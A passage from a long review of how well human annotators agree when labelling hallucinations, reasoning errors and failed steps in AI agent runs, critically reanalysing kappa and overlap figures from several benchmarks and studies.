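Studies that ask people to label the kind of hallucination sometimes report nearly the same agreement as the yes/no audit. *HalluVerse25* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin, 2025) used three kinds. An entity error names the wrong person, place or organisation, such as saying a politician founded the Democratic Party of Japan instead of Indonesia's National Awakening Party. A relation error changes how things are connected, such as describing a war as "with Japan" instead of "against Japan". A sentence error adds something largely invented, such as a companion of Muhammad winning the Nobel Prize for Physics. Two native speakers per language labelled each sentence with one of the three kinds, or with 0 if it had no hallucination or was ungrammatical. Kappa was 0.75 for English, 0.72 for Arabic and 0.81 for Turkish.

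But GPT-4 made these errors on request, not while trying to answer a question. The researchers had it edit true sentences from Wikipedia biographies, introducing an error of a randomly chosen kind into each. The annotators saw the original and edited sentences together, so they knew what was true and where the error was. They had little to do beyond naming the change, which GPT-4 had made to fit one of the names. A kappa of 0.72 to 0.81 is good evidence that people can apply the three definitions to clear cases, but it is little evidence of how they would do with an unmarked biography that mixes true, false and half-true statements.

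The follow-up, *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), is one of the few studies that include summaries. It applies the same method to reference answers and to summaries of dialogues, in four languages. Average kappas run from 0.74 for Hindi to 0.83 for English, but each average covers both tasks, so there is no separate figure for summaries. These errors were also planted, and many attempts at relation errors in Turkish and Hindi were ungrammatical, so the annotators gave them a 0.

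Results were worse in a study with more categories and some natural errors. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) built a set of labelled answers to questions about images, using 12 categories such as "Object", "Calculation Error" and "Spatial Relation". The model Gemini-3-Pro planted hallucinations in correct answers, and marked and classified the existing ones in answers that were already wrong. Three people then each judged whether the model's spans and categories were right for the same 100 answers. Two accepted the labels for 80 answers, and the third for 76.

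Those percentages show how often each person approved of the model's labels, not how often the three people agreed with each other. They often approved of different labels. The three pairs gave the same verdict on 76%, 74% and 66% of the answers. Because approval was so common, chance alone would produce agreement of 66% to 68%, so the kappas are only about 0.25, 0.24 and 0.01. In the pair that agreed least, one person rejected the model's labels on 20 answers and the other on 24, but they both rejected the labels on only 5 of the same answers, as expected by chance.

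Jin and colleagues emphasise that a majority accepted the labels for 86 answers. It follows from their figures that all three checkers accepted them for only 54. A test answer contains between four and five hallucinated spans on average, so a checker may have rejected an answer's labels because of a single doubtful one. The checkers might have agreed more often if they had judged each span separately. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to the categories, such as whether a wrong number is a "Numerical Attribute" or a "Calculation Error". That is plausible, but the checkers gave a single verdict on spans and categories together, so the percentages can't confirm it.

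None of these three datasets grades how serious a hallucination is. For severity, the translation studies remain the main evidence.

### Where does the hallucination begin and end?

People can agree on what kind of error an answer contains but mark different words. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SHEEP, a collection of 20,000 labelled answers to questions about images. A model had written in French that a black sheep was grazing, and that its lowered head showed it was busy eating the surrounding grass. Three annotators all labelled this "invention", meaning it refers to something absent from the image. The instructions asked them to mark the fewest characters that would need changing. One marked four separate phrases, another marked two longer stretches, and the third marked the whole answer. The Jaccard overlaps between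 pairs of annotators, computed from the published positions, are 0.54, 0.58 and 0.66.

*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of California, Santa Cruz team's entry in a competition to find hallucinated spans in models' answers. The reference labels were the text that more than half of the organisers' annotators had marked. To understand the task better, the team members labelled the English validation set themselves. Their average overlap with the reference was 0.43, and individual results ranged from 0.37 to 0.48. The team's best system reached 0.57.

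Huang and colleagues' best annotator scored 0.48, higher than four of the seven basic pipelines they compared on the same set, although they write that this annotator did worse than all of their systems. The score measures closeness to what another group of people had marked, so the results don't show that models are better than people at spotting false statements. The team suggests that the overlap was low because its members lacked the exact reference texts that the original annotators had used and may have followed different guidelines.

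The comparison between pipelines lends some support to the first reason. A pipeline that extracted doubtful text without looking anything up scored 0.41, close to the human average. The same method scored 0.55 when it had search results for the question. Some of the apparent human disagreement about spans may therefore come from people having seen different evidence. On the second reason, the best system had an advantage over people because the team had searched automatically for a prompt whose output matched the reference labels. But this tuning explains only a little of the gap, since two untuned pipelines also scored 0.55.

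Annotators did somewhat better in a small check in *ENOKI* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026). Two people marked unsupported text in 100 natural answers from a collection whose answers average more than 5,000 characters. They agreed on about 80% of the characters, with a kappa of 0.58. Those figures imply that they marked roughly two-fifths of the text, far more than in most answers. Because the labels are so evenly divided, the rare-category problem hardly arises.

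These span scores can't be compared directly. For the same pair of marks, a Jaccard overlap of 0.43, the UCSC team's average, equals an F1 of 0.60. The character-level F1 of 0.43 for translations corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of about 0.27.

### Does agreement fall as the question gets finer?

The hallucination studies report a kappa of 0.81 for whether an answer is wrong, 0.72 to 0.81 for the kind of error, and 0.58 for exactly which characters are wrong. This apparent decline may not be due to the question alone, because the studies also differ in their texts, annotators and source of errors. SHEEP offers a better test because the same three people judged whether each answer contained an error, what kind it was and where it appeared. The figures below, from Mickus and colleagues, cover answers written by five models.

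| Language | Presence (alpha) | Kind, where all three saw an error (alpha) | Span (Jaccard) | Span and kind (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Italian | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Chinese | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

Annotators agreed about as well on the kind of error as on whether there was one, and in French they agreed clearly better on the kind. The two columns use different versions of alpha. For presence, Mickus and colleagues fixed chance agreement at one half, however common hallucinations were. The standard version would give the same value or a lower one, so this choice may have raised the presence scores but cannot have lowered them. Before any correction for chance, two annotators agreed on presence for 66% to 75% of the answers, far below the 90% in the audit of short factual answers.

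Annotators find it hard to agree on whether an answer contains an error because this depends heavily on what counts as support from the image. Under the guidelines, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Many answers fall between these two cases. Once all three annotators have seen an error, they mostly choose among five fairly distinct kinds. They most often confuse "invention" with "mischaracterization", which means describing something in the image incorrectly.

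The comparison favours agreement on kind, because the second column leaves out every answer on which the annotators disagreed about whether there was an error. Those answers are likely to be the least clear. For answers that a model had preselected as likely to contain particular kinds of error, alpha for kind was 0.50 with the disputed answers left out and 0.41 with all answers included. The researchers also compared only the first span that each person marked. Comparing the longest spans instead gave lower agreement.

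The span columns use raw overlap, with no correction for chance, so they can be compared with each other but not ranked against the alphas. Requiring people to agree on the kind of error as well as the words lowers the overlap by about 0.10 in every language. Each extra condition can only remove matches, and much of the familiar decline in agreement occurs because a label with three parts gives people three chances to disagree. This doesn't mean the finer parts are harder to judge. In SHEEP, and in the long translations that people hardly ever agreed had no errors, people had at least as much trouble judging whether anything was wrong as they did with the finer parts.

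### Planted errors and proposed labels

SHEEP also contains 1,600 answers that people wrote with deliberate errors. Each writer had to produce an otherwise coherent answer with one kind of mistake, which had to be discoverable from the image. The annotators who labelled the models' answers also labelled these, without seeing the intended kind. Comparing agreement on the two sets gives an estimate of how much planting errors raises agreement. *HalluVerse25* can't be used for this because all of its errors were planted.

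Agreement was considerably higher on the human-written answers than on randomly chosen answers from models. Mickus and colleagues report an alpha of 0.57 instead of 0.41 for whether an answer contained an error, with raw agreement of about 79% instead of 71%. For the kind of error, where all three annotators saw one, alpha was 0.63 instead of 0.43. Some of this difference comes from the make-up of the two sets. The writers spread their errors evenly over four kinds, and chance-corrected coefficients tend to be higher when categories are balanced. Nearly every human-written answer also contains an error, while most of the random ones have none, and the version of alpha used for presence doesn't adjust for that. But errors designed to be discoverable and to belong to one category are presumably also easier to recognise.

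Even so, annotators sometimes found nothing wrong where a writer had planted a mistake. Agreement on natural errors also varied with the model that made them. Alpha for presence was 0.50 on answers from one of the five models and 0.30 on answers from another, a wider gap than the one between planted and random errors. An agreement figure measured on one model's mistakes may therefore not hold for another's, even with the same annotators and instructions.

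People also seem to agree more readily with an error they have been shown than with one they have to find. In the re-annotation experiment, translators who reviewed a colleague's marks kept 62% of them unchanged for Chinese to English and 67% for English to German. They altered another 12% to 13%, deleted the rest, and added more than half as many new marks as there were originally. If kept and altered marks both count as overlapping, the F1 between the colleague's marks and the reviewed version would be roughly 0.64 to 0.68. Translators who worked independently on data from the same competition reached 0.51 on overlap. The comparison is rough because the texts were not identical.

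Some of that extra agreement is probably real, because a reviewer may recognise an error they would have overlooked. To find out how much might be deference, Riley and colleagues added false marks to one document per language pair. Each was a random stretch of one or two tokens that none of the three original annotators had marked, labelled as a major error with a random category. The reviewers, all professionals, left 13% of these marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. A few reviewers raised these averages considerably, including one who accepted 79% of the false marks. The median reviewer accepted 9% and 14%, respectively.

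Jin and colleagues included no false labels of this sort when they had people check the spans and categories in *HalluScope*. Each checker accepted 76% to 80% of the labels, but without false ones for comparison, we can't tell how many the checker would have chosen unprompted and how many only looked reasonable once a model had proposed them.

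## Can people agree on why a model's reasoning went wrong?

Anyone with the answer key can tell whether a model got a maths problem right, but explaining a wrong answer requires judging the steps that led to it. Researchers often turn these judgements into statistics about which kinds of error a model makes most. Beesetty (2026) tried to produce such a statistic in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*. One kind of error dominated in every model in the first results, but Beesetty checked them and found that most of this pattern came from the labelling procedure.

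"Compositional Collapse" is the category for errors in which a model identifies a required part of a problem, then drops or misuses it. Suppose a baker makes 40 loaves, gives 5 to a neighbour and sells the rest for $3 each. The model writes that 5 loaves aren't for sale, then multiplies 40 by 3 and answers $120 instead of $105. Its multiplication is correct, but it doesn't subtract the 5 loaves it had already identified as not for sale.

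Twelve models attempted 22 school-level word problems, each in nine of eleven languages. The 22 problems were versions of only eight, with different numbers. The attempts produced 2,316 usable records, 1,546 of them wrong answers. One fixed model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which Beesetty calls the inspector, read the question, the reference answer and the response. It judged whether the answer was correct and looked separately for three kinds of failure, quoting any evidence it found. Besides Collapse, these were "Reasoning Drift", where the early steps are right but a later one introduces an error that carries through, and "Format Instability", where the required output structure breaks. Failures with no evidence for any of the three went into a leftover category, "Mismodeling".

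### When two labels fit one failure

The baker example is also Drift, because the model's early steps are right and a later one introduces the mistake. The inspector found evidence for more than one category in 775 of the 1,546 real failures (50.1%), and in 761 of those the categories were exactly Collapse and Drift. But the program that turned this evidence into statistics gave each failure a single label. It tested for Collapse first and considered Drift only if there was no evidence of Collapse.

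Take ten failures in roughly the proportions that Beesetty found.

| Evidence | Failures | Label if Collapse comes first | Label if Drift comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse only | 3 | Collapse | Collapse |
| Drift only | 1 | Drift | Drift |
| Both | 5 | Collapse | Drift |
| Neither | 1 | Mismodeling | Mismodeling |

Testing for Collapse first gives 8 cases of Collapse and 1 of Drift, while testing for Drift first gives 3 of Collapse and 6 of Drift. Changing the order makes the model's main failure seem to be Drift instead of Collapse, even though nobody has reread the responses.

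The three categories that have their own evidence can be put in six possible orders. Depending on the order, Collapse's share of the real failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, and Drift's from 14.9% to 64.7%. Each was the most common category in three of the six orders. A category's highest share counts every failure with any evidence for it, and its lowest counts only failures with evidence for it alone. The difference, about 50 points for both, is the share of failures with evidence for that category and at least one other.

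The order can reverse a comparison between models. When Collapse comes first, it accounts for 90% of the failures of Neural-Chat-7b, the least accurate model, and 62.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's. When Drift comes first, Collapse accounts for 52% of Sonnet's failures and at most 26% of Neural-Chat's, because the other 74% of Neural-Chat's are labeled Drift. The order affects Neural-Chat more because 72% of its failures fit two categories, compared with 11% of Sonnet's.

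Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse dominates and instead reported the share of failures with any evidence of it, which doesn't depend on the order. That share is above half in eleven of the twelve models. People who must choose a single label, as Mara and Tom did, face the same problem if each has a private rule about which error takes priority.

### Two people and an inspector

The ordering effect would matter even if the inspector's evidence were perfect. To check that evidence, Beesetty had one native speaker of each of the eleven languages review a sample of 179 responses. The reviewers saw the same question, reference answer and response as the inspector, but not its verdict or the name of the category. They said whether the final answer was correct and, if it wasn't, whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. The instructions described this pattern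 in plain words and gave one example.

The reviewers and the inspector agreed on correctness for 97.8% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.93. All four disagreements involved text that had been cut short. On the 142 answers that the reviewers judged wrong, they agreed with the inspector about Collapse only 72 times (50.7%). Chance alone would produce 45.7% agreement, so kappa is 0.09. The rare-category problem doesn't explain the low kappa, since Gwet's AC1 is even lower, at 0.015. Of the 70 disagreements about Collapse, the inspector alone saw it in 56 and the reviewer alone in 14.

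Beesetty tested whether the category was too vague to use by asking a different native speaker of each language to label the same 142 answers. The second reviewers marked 21 "Unclear". On the other 121, the first and second reviewers agreed 83.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.79). Neither group agreed with the inspector much more than chance would predict.

| Who labelled Collapse | Answers compared | Kappa |
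|---|---|---|
| First human and second human | 121 | 0.66 |
| First human and inspector | 121 | 0.07 |
| Second human and inspector | 121 | 0.09 |
| First human and inspector with the human instructions | 106 | 0.54 |
| Second human and inspector with the human instructions | 106 | 0.64 |
| Inspector with its original and the human instructions | 106 | 0.20 |

The kappa of 0.66 leaves out the 21 answers that the second reviewers found hardest and marked "Unclear". Counting them all as "no" barely changes kappa, to 0.65, but counting them all as "yes" lowers it to 0.47. The results differ so much because the first reviewers had said "no" to 18 of the 21, as can be worked out from the published counts. Treating "Unclear" as a third label gives a kappa of about 0.48. That seems a fairer estimate for someone who needs a label on every item, although the first reviewers never used their "Not sure"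 option. Beesetty cannot establish whether the two groups differed in this way because of the people or the instructions.

The bottom three rows of the table come from an experiment in which Beesetty gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same answers again, with the human reviewers' instructions word for word. Its agreement with the second human rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the 106 answers where both humans and the model gave a definite label. It also labeled 44% of those answers Collapse, about as often as people did. Changing the model's instructions altered its labels far more than switching reviewers altered the human labels.

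The two sets of instructions differed in four ways. The inspector's definition included details that the model had "noticed or invented", while the human definition covered only details the model had noticed. The inspector had to look for evidence of every kind of failure in every response, which may encourage finding some, whereas people answered one yes/no question about answers they already considered wrong. Only the people saw an example. The inspector's prompt also included an instruction to judge the response against the reference answer. Beesetty changed all four at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. It does show that the original low agreement was mostly due to the prompt, so 0.09 is a poor guide to how ambiguous the category is.

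The two humans also used the same definition and example, so they may have agreed partly because both looked for failures resembling the example. Beesetty therefore claims only that people can reproduce the label under these instructions. A round with a different example, or none, would test whether they can reproduce it more generally.

### The missing spots

The inspector found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers did. Beesetty split the sample and found that nearly all of this excess came from one round of two problems. The ratio was 4.18 in that round and 1.17 in the rest of the sample.

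In the English version of these problems, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", and the solver must find the percentage of all the puppies that are spotted. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots". The reference answer, 89% (801 out of 900), includes Ibrahim's 702 puppies as spotted. Without the phrase, only 99 of the 900 puppies are known to be spotted, which gives 11%, the answer the models gave in Bengali. None of the twelve models got either problem right in either language.

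The inspector labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers in the sample as Collapse, while the two rounds of human reviewers gave that label to 4 and 8. One second-round reviewer noted, without being asked, that the model had counted the 702 puppies as unspotted because the text didn't mention spots. On one answer, the inspector criticised the model for treating the puppy count as a spot count, which makes sense for the English problem but not for the translation the model received. Labelling these failures Collapse attributes a translator's mistake to the model.

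The faulty translations explain much of the inspector's excess but little of the low agreement, since kappa between the reviewers and the inspector is still only 0.18 when the whole round is excluded. In another damaged problem, the source has eight vacant apartments in each of five complexes, but the Chinese version makes every apartment vacant, which changes the answer from 40 to 500. Beesetty caught that error by comparing the numbers across translations, but the same check can't detect a missing description such as "with spots". Reference answers can also be wrong without any translation. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

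Beesetty recommends four checks before comparing failure rates between models: rerunning the single-label program with the tests in another order, reporting how often a failure fits several categories, having people label an independent sample that covers the hard cases, and tracing any one-sided disagreement to the items that cause it. The first two need no new labels. Early responses can skew the third. When only six languages had come back, the inspector and the reviewers found Collapse almost equally often (62% and 59%), because the models did best in those languages. In this study, a second human label on each item was at least as valuable as any of the four checks, since without it Beesetty would have blamed the category.

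This evidence covers one category, one inspector and eight school-level problems, so it can't show how often other taxonomies have the same trouble. Each language had only one reviewer per round, so a strict reviewer can't be distinguished from a language in which models fail differently. In Swahili, the inspector found Collapse in 82% of the wrong answers and the reviewer in 18%, and either explanation would fit. The human kappa of 0.66 pools eleven pairs of people, and agreement may vary widely between pairs. Beesetty reviewed the Telugu responses in the first round, and Bengali and Telugu supplied 52 of the 142 answers from just two problems. The study also doesn't show that unreliable labels change the ranking of models, because people can disagree about individual answers and still arrive at similar totals.

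### Where was the first wrong step?

A team can ask only where the reasoning first goes wrong, without naming the kind of error. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made this approach popular with PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels on the steps of model-written maths solutions. The labels were used to train a reward model. People marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative one. The neutral label made it possible to postpone hard decisions, for example about a step that was technically valid but subtly misleading.

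To join the main phase, labellers had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Lightman and colleagues later used more test questions to remove people whose work had slipped. These checks show that the labellers followed the researchers' standard fairly well, but they don't measure how often two labellers would independently have stopped at the same step.

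*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. People with doctoral-level mathematical expertise labelled its 3,400 solutions, marking the earliest step that contained an error or saying that there was none. Many hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three had given the same answer. The table shows how often the first three all agreed.

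| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without one |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (mostly Olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

People agree less as the problems get harder, and they always agree much less when the solution contains an error. This is partly because they have several steps to choose from when locating an error, but only one way to label a solution as correct.

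The percentages also overstate agreement, because they cover only the solutions that stayed in the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions, nearly always because even five experts hadn't produced three matching labels. When those solutions are included, the first three experts were unanimous on only about 46%. These disagreements were about where errors occurred. The researchers did not collect error types because they considered sorting errors into kinds intractable.

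Yeadon and colleagues tried to collect labels for the kind of error in a pilot, where six annotators independently labelled 18 solutions to hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step. Allowing a difference of one step raised the last figure to 64%. When labelling the kind of error, annotators used the same two categories in about three-quarters of their judgements. The researchers dropped that question from the main study.

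Much of the disagreement over steps was about exploration, such as when a model tries conservation of energy, finds that it doesn't help and moves on. Under the final rules, this is an error only if the model made a false claim along the way, even one it later abandoned. Annotators must also label the earliest false step, even if a later one caused the wrong answer. If the model writes in step 2 that a body fell from a height of 2R when the problem gives R, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number, the label is step 2. The researchers chose this rule to avoid a second, less reliable judgement about causes.

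Locating the error remained hard even with these rules. In the main study, Yeadon and colleagues compared the physicists' labels with those from a structured debate between two models. The two sources agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance. The chance-corrected agreement was about 0.43. The lead author settled the differences without knowing which label came from which source.

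More context can help annotators judge whether a model abandoned a promising approach. For *ARBOR* (2026), a method that locates failures in long chains of thought, annotators judged steps where a model had given up an approach. In 11 cases, about one in eight, they couldn't tell from the text alone whether the approach was still promising. After seeing where the approach came from and the result of an automatic check on it, they settled 9 of the 11, agreeing with the check in 7. Because they had seen the check's result, some of those decisions may reflect deference to it, as with the translators who accepted false error marks.

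Several newer datasets report higher agreement on steps, but under easier conditions. In *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked the first wrong step in scientific and logical reasoning and chose one of five error types. About 15% of the items dropped out, and all three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the 3,595 that remained (the figures for the nine subjects average closer to 81%). But by then, annotators who disagreed had seen one another's labels and reasons in up to two further rounds. In the logic problems, between 81% and 95% of the errors were of a single type, "logical", which left little room to disagree about the type.

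For *MedPRMBench* (2026), pairs of physicians independently reviewed 1,000 chains of medical reasoning and reached a kappa of 0.69 on which steps were wrong. The chains contained planted errors, and both physicians started with the same proposed labels, which stood unless they corrected them. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), three evaluators of puzzle solutions agreed on 89% to 93% of their judgements. These percentages are hard to interpret without a correction for chance, particularly because the guidelines told the evaluators to mark an error whenever they were uncertain.

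### Categories drawn from the errors themselves

Beesetty defined Collapse before looking at the failures. Other researchers, like Barke and colleagues, build their categories from the errors they find, often with a model's help. Agreement in the 2026 studies that report it is close to the 0.66 between Beesetty's reviewers, though one might expect categories built from the errors to fit them better.

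Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, studied errors in understanding what speakers imply. GPT-4.1-mini read batches of wrong answers and proposed recurring failures, which became five categories, such as "missed communicative intent" and "literal / surface bias". Three people then labelled the same 40 errors. They could give each error several labels, so the order of tests couldn't distort the results. They agreed on 84% of the yes/no decisions, with an average kappa of 0.63 (from 0.55 to 0.71 between pairs). The model agreed with them about as well, with a kappa of 0.61 when all five categories were pooled, but only 0.50 when the categories' separate kappas were averaged. Park and colleagues don't report that average for the humans, who may also have agreed less on the less common kinds of failure.

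Agreement was somewhat higher in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), a study of models working with Vietnamese legal texts. Two of five law students labeled each of 480 outputs, using nine error categories refined with legal experts. Their kappa before discussion was 0.72. The sample is one of the larger ones for a taxonomy of reasoning errors, and the raters had relevant training, but a single coefficient for all nine categories doesn't show which ones the raters disagreed on most.

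*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines why models do worse when a question arrives as an image instead of text. GPT-5.2 produced 415 short descriptions of errors, and people reviewed, merged and grouped them into seven main categories. To test the categories, the researchers compared labels that two human experts had agreed on with labels from GPT-5.2 and Claude. Kappa was 0.57 between the experts and GPT-5.2, 0.69 between the experts and Claude, and 0.64 between the two models. The paper gives no figure for how well the two experts agreed before they settled on a label.

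The sample was also small. The researchers drew 50 errors, but percentages such as 81.8% are impossible with 50 items and would fit 44. If the experts couldn't agree on the missing errors, the kappas are too high. Even without that problem, the kappa of 0.57 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.79.

Annotators disagreed most about whether an error was conceptual or a failure of reasoning. The instructions define a conceptual error as stating a false fact and a reasoning error as misapplying correct knowledge. When a model uses a legal doctrine in the wrong situation, either label could fit, depending on whether the annotator thinks the model misunderstood the doctrine or the case. Sun, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this boundary matters to their main conclusion that images make models reason less without damaging their knowledge or logic. They base this conclusion on the finding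 that both kinds of error kept about the same share when the input changed. Confusing the two would not change their combined share, so that part of the finding is fairly safe. The separate shares are less reliable, because a real shift from one kind to the other could go unnoticed if annotators drew the line differently for the short answers that models give to images.

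## Can people agree on where and how an agent's run failed?

An agent's run is harder to judge than a chain of reasoning because it also contains web pages, files, tool results and often messages between several agents, any of which can carry a mistake forward. Annotators usually have to say which step made the run fail and what kind of failure it was. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the responsible agent or step.

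Most failed runs contain several mistakes that could have caused the failure. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs, each of which already had one error labelled as critical. The annotators found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, and longer runs had more. Of the 331 that weren't critical, the agents later repaired 62%. Another 7% stayed harmless. In one case, an agent miscounted four search results as two but never used the count. The other 104, about two per run, persisted to the end. Including the critical error, an annotator who rules out the repaired and harmless ones still has about three candidates per run, and some of those may be consequences of others.

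Annotators also need an idea of what the agent should have done. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) describes a run in which one analyst expects the agents to start by searching the web, while another thinks that starting with code is fine. The first will blame the decision to write code, while the second will look for the first error in the code. Both have read the trace correctly, and the task doesn't specify which plan was right.

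### Which step made the run fail?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced the benchmark Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In its formal definition of the decisive error, Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that mistake corrected) = 0

and the label goes to the decisive mistake with the smallest t. The steps before t stay as they were, while the later ones are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, that last condition makes the first mistake in almost any run decisive, even if the agent soon repaired it, because everything after the correction is assumed to go well.

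The annotators' instructions differed from the definition. Annotators first chose the one agent most directly responsible, with some allowance for subjectivity, and then a step by that agent. If several agents had made mistakes, they picked the one whose mistake was most serious, and if no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to pick one. The most serious mistake and the earliest decisive one can easily be different steps, so two annotators could disagree because one followed the definition and the other followed the instructions.

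Who&When doesn't report how often independent annotators chose the same step. Three experts divided the runs equally, so each run initially had one label. They marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain, discussed those until they all agreed, and then checked some of one another's work. The uncertain labels show that people with experience of agents often doubted their own answers, even when they could take their time. Their share isn't a disagreement rate, though, because two people can be confident about different steps. The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the task, or about 27 minutes per run. They spent part of that time opening the websites an agent had visited, to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

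Some of their doubt may have come from missing evidence. Who&When's logs record what the agents wrote but not the full prompts and context they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* concludes that in at least 21% of these runs, a developer couldn't reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone. Its own benchmark, TraceElephant, also records the inputs. A GPT-4o agent found the labelled step in 30% of runs with the complete traces, compared with 17% with only the outputs.

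TraceElephant's annotators labeled 220 failed runs and measured their agreement before discussing the labels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. By Krippendorff's thresholds, the agent labels are reliable enough for tentative conclusions, and the step labels fall just short. The description of the first round could mean that all three annotators read every run or that they divided the runs between them, so it is unclear how many runs these coefficients cover.

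TraceElephant defines the failing step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to check facts, the run is still recoverable until the checker misses the invention, so the checker gets the blame. In the example of the town's population, this rule supports Tom, who blamed the approval, over Mara, who blamed the invented figure. If "inevitable" were taken literally, few failures would qualify before the final answer, because an agent could nearly always go back and search again. But in two of the three systems that TraceElephant covers, the labelled steps cluster near the start. The annotators must therefore have judged what the system could realistically have recovered from, which leaves room for disagreement.

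Agreement on a single step can be much higher. For their own benchmark, Qi and colleagues had three annotators label each of 486 failed runs with the earliest mistake that caused the failure, ignoring mistakes the agent later fixed. Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 on tasks where an agent uses tools while talking to a user, and 0.67 on coding tasks. The coding runs were longer, averaging 120 steps instead of 29, but they also required annotators to understand code, so length may not be the only reason for the gap. Failures in conversations with a user may also come from one easily identified action, such as submitting the wrong order.

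Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repair or Resample?* that kappa isn't defined for step labels, because step 12 in one run has nothing to do with step 12 in another. If researchers compute it anyway, using the step numbers as categories, the labels spread over so many numbers that the correction for chance is small. A step kappa of 0.67 on long runs is then only slightly lower than the raw agreement.

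### One node and up to four categories

Luan and colleagues built SymFail, which has the most detailed agreement figures of these benchmarks. They ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks and kept the 536 failed runs. Three annotators with software backgrounds first practised on examples with reference labels. They then independently chose the earliest node (a recorded event, such as an agent's action or a tool's result) where the trace showed an error that someone could act on and that led to the failure. They also chose every category that applied at that node, and one primary category.

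The four categories, from the MAST taxonomy, are a broken task constraint, repeated or stalled progress, an unresolved runtime problem, and a mismatch between plan, action and outcome.

| What the annotators chose | Fleiss' kappa | Pairs that agreed | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary category | 0.62 | 90% | 86% |
| Exact set of categories | 0.57 | 65% | 52% |
| Broken constraint: yes or no | 0.70 | 94% | 91% |
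| Stalled progress: yes or no | 0.37 | 79% | 69% |
| Unresolved problem: yes or no | 0.72 | 86% | 79% |
| Mismatch: yes or no | 0.69 | 88% | 83% |
| Exact node | not defined | 81% | 74% |

The 81% for pairs choosing the same node follows from the published counts, in which all three annotators agreed on the node for 396 runs and exactly two agreed for another 118. The annotators agreed well on where the failure was and fairly well on three of the four categories, but all three gave the same node, primary category and set of categories for only 39% of the runs.

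Stalled progress was hard to label because agents often have good reasons to try again. Under the guidance, one justified retry, or a retry with new information, doesn't count as stalled progress. Repetition counts only after the trace has shown that the current plan can't work, and annotators can easily disagree about when that happened. The kappa and raw agreement imply that annotators marked stalled progress in roughly a fifth of cases, and that when one marked it, another did so only about half the time. Luan and colleagues cite the low agreement as a reason for the retry rule, so it isn't clear whether the annotators had the rule from the start.

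The kappa of 0.62 for the primary category is less reliable than it looks, because the published figures are inconsistent. With 90% raw agreement, a kappa that low requires chance agreement of about 73%, so the annotators must have chosen one category roughly 85% of the time. But the most common primary category in the final labels covers only 38% of the runs. The final reviewer supposedly kept at least one annotator's complete answer, including the primary category, in 81% of the runs. Overruling every annotator in the other 19% couldn't have reduced a category's share from 85% to 38%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

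That reviewer was a fourth annotator who read each trace along with the other three annotators' labels and could change anything. In 79% of runs, the final categories were all those that any of the three had proposed. In the other 21%, the reviewer added or removed some. As a result, the final labels assign an average of 2.8 of the four categories to each failure, which limits how well they can distinguish one failure from another. The reviewer alone added 86 of the 288 final labels for stalled progress, so anyone using SymFail to test a detector of stalled progress would be relying on one person's judgement for 30% of the positive cases.

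### Marking every wrong step

In and colleagues reject the idea that a failed run has one decisive step. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, they hired three experts with at least five years' experience in AI to read 289 runs. The experts marked every step as correct or incorrect. For each incorrect step, they explained the problem and what the agent should have done instead.

Of the steps that at least one expert marked as incorrect, all three experts marked 16%, exactly two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%. These percentages exclude steps that no expert marked, so they understate agreement across all steps. For example, if the experts together mark 10 steps in a 30-step run, they also agree that the other 20 were fine.

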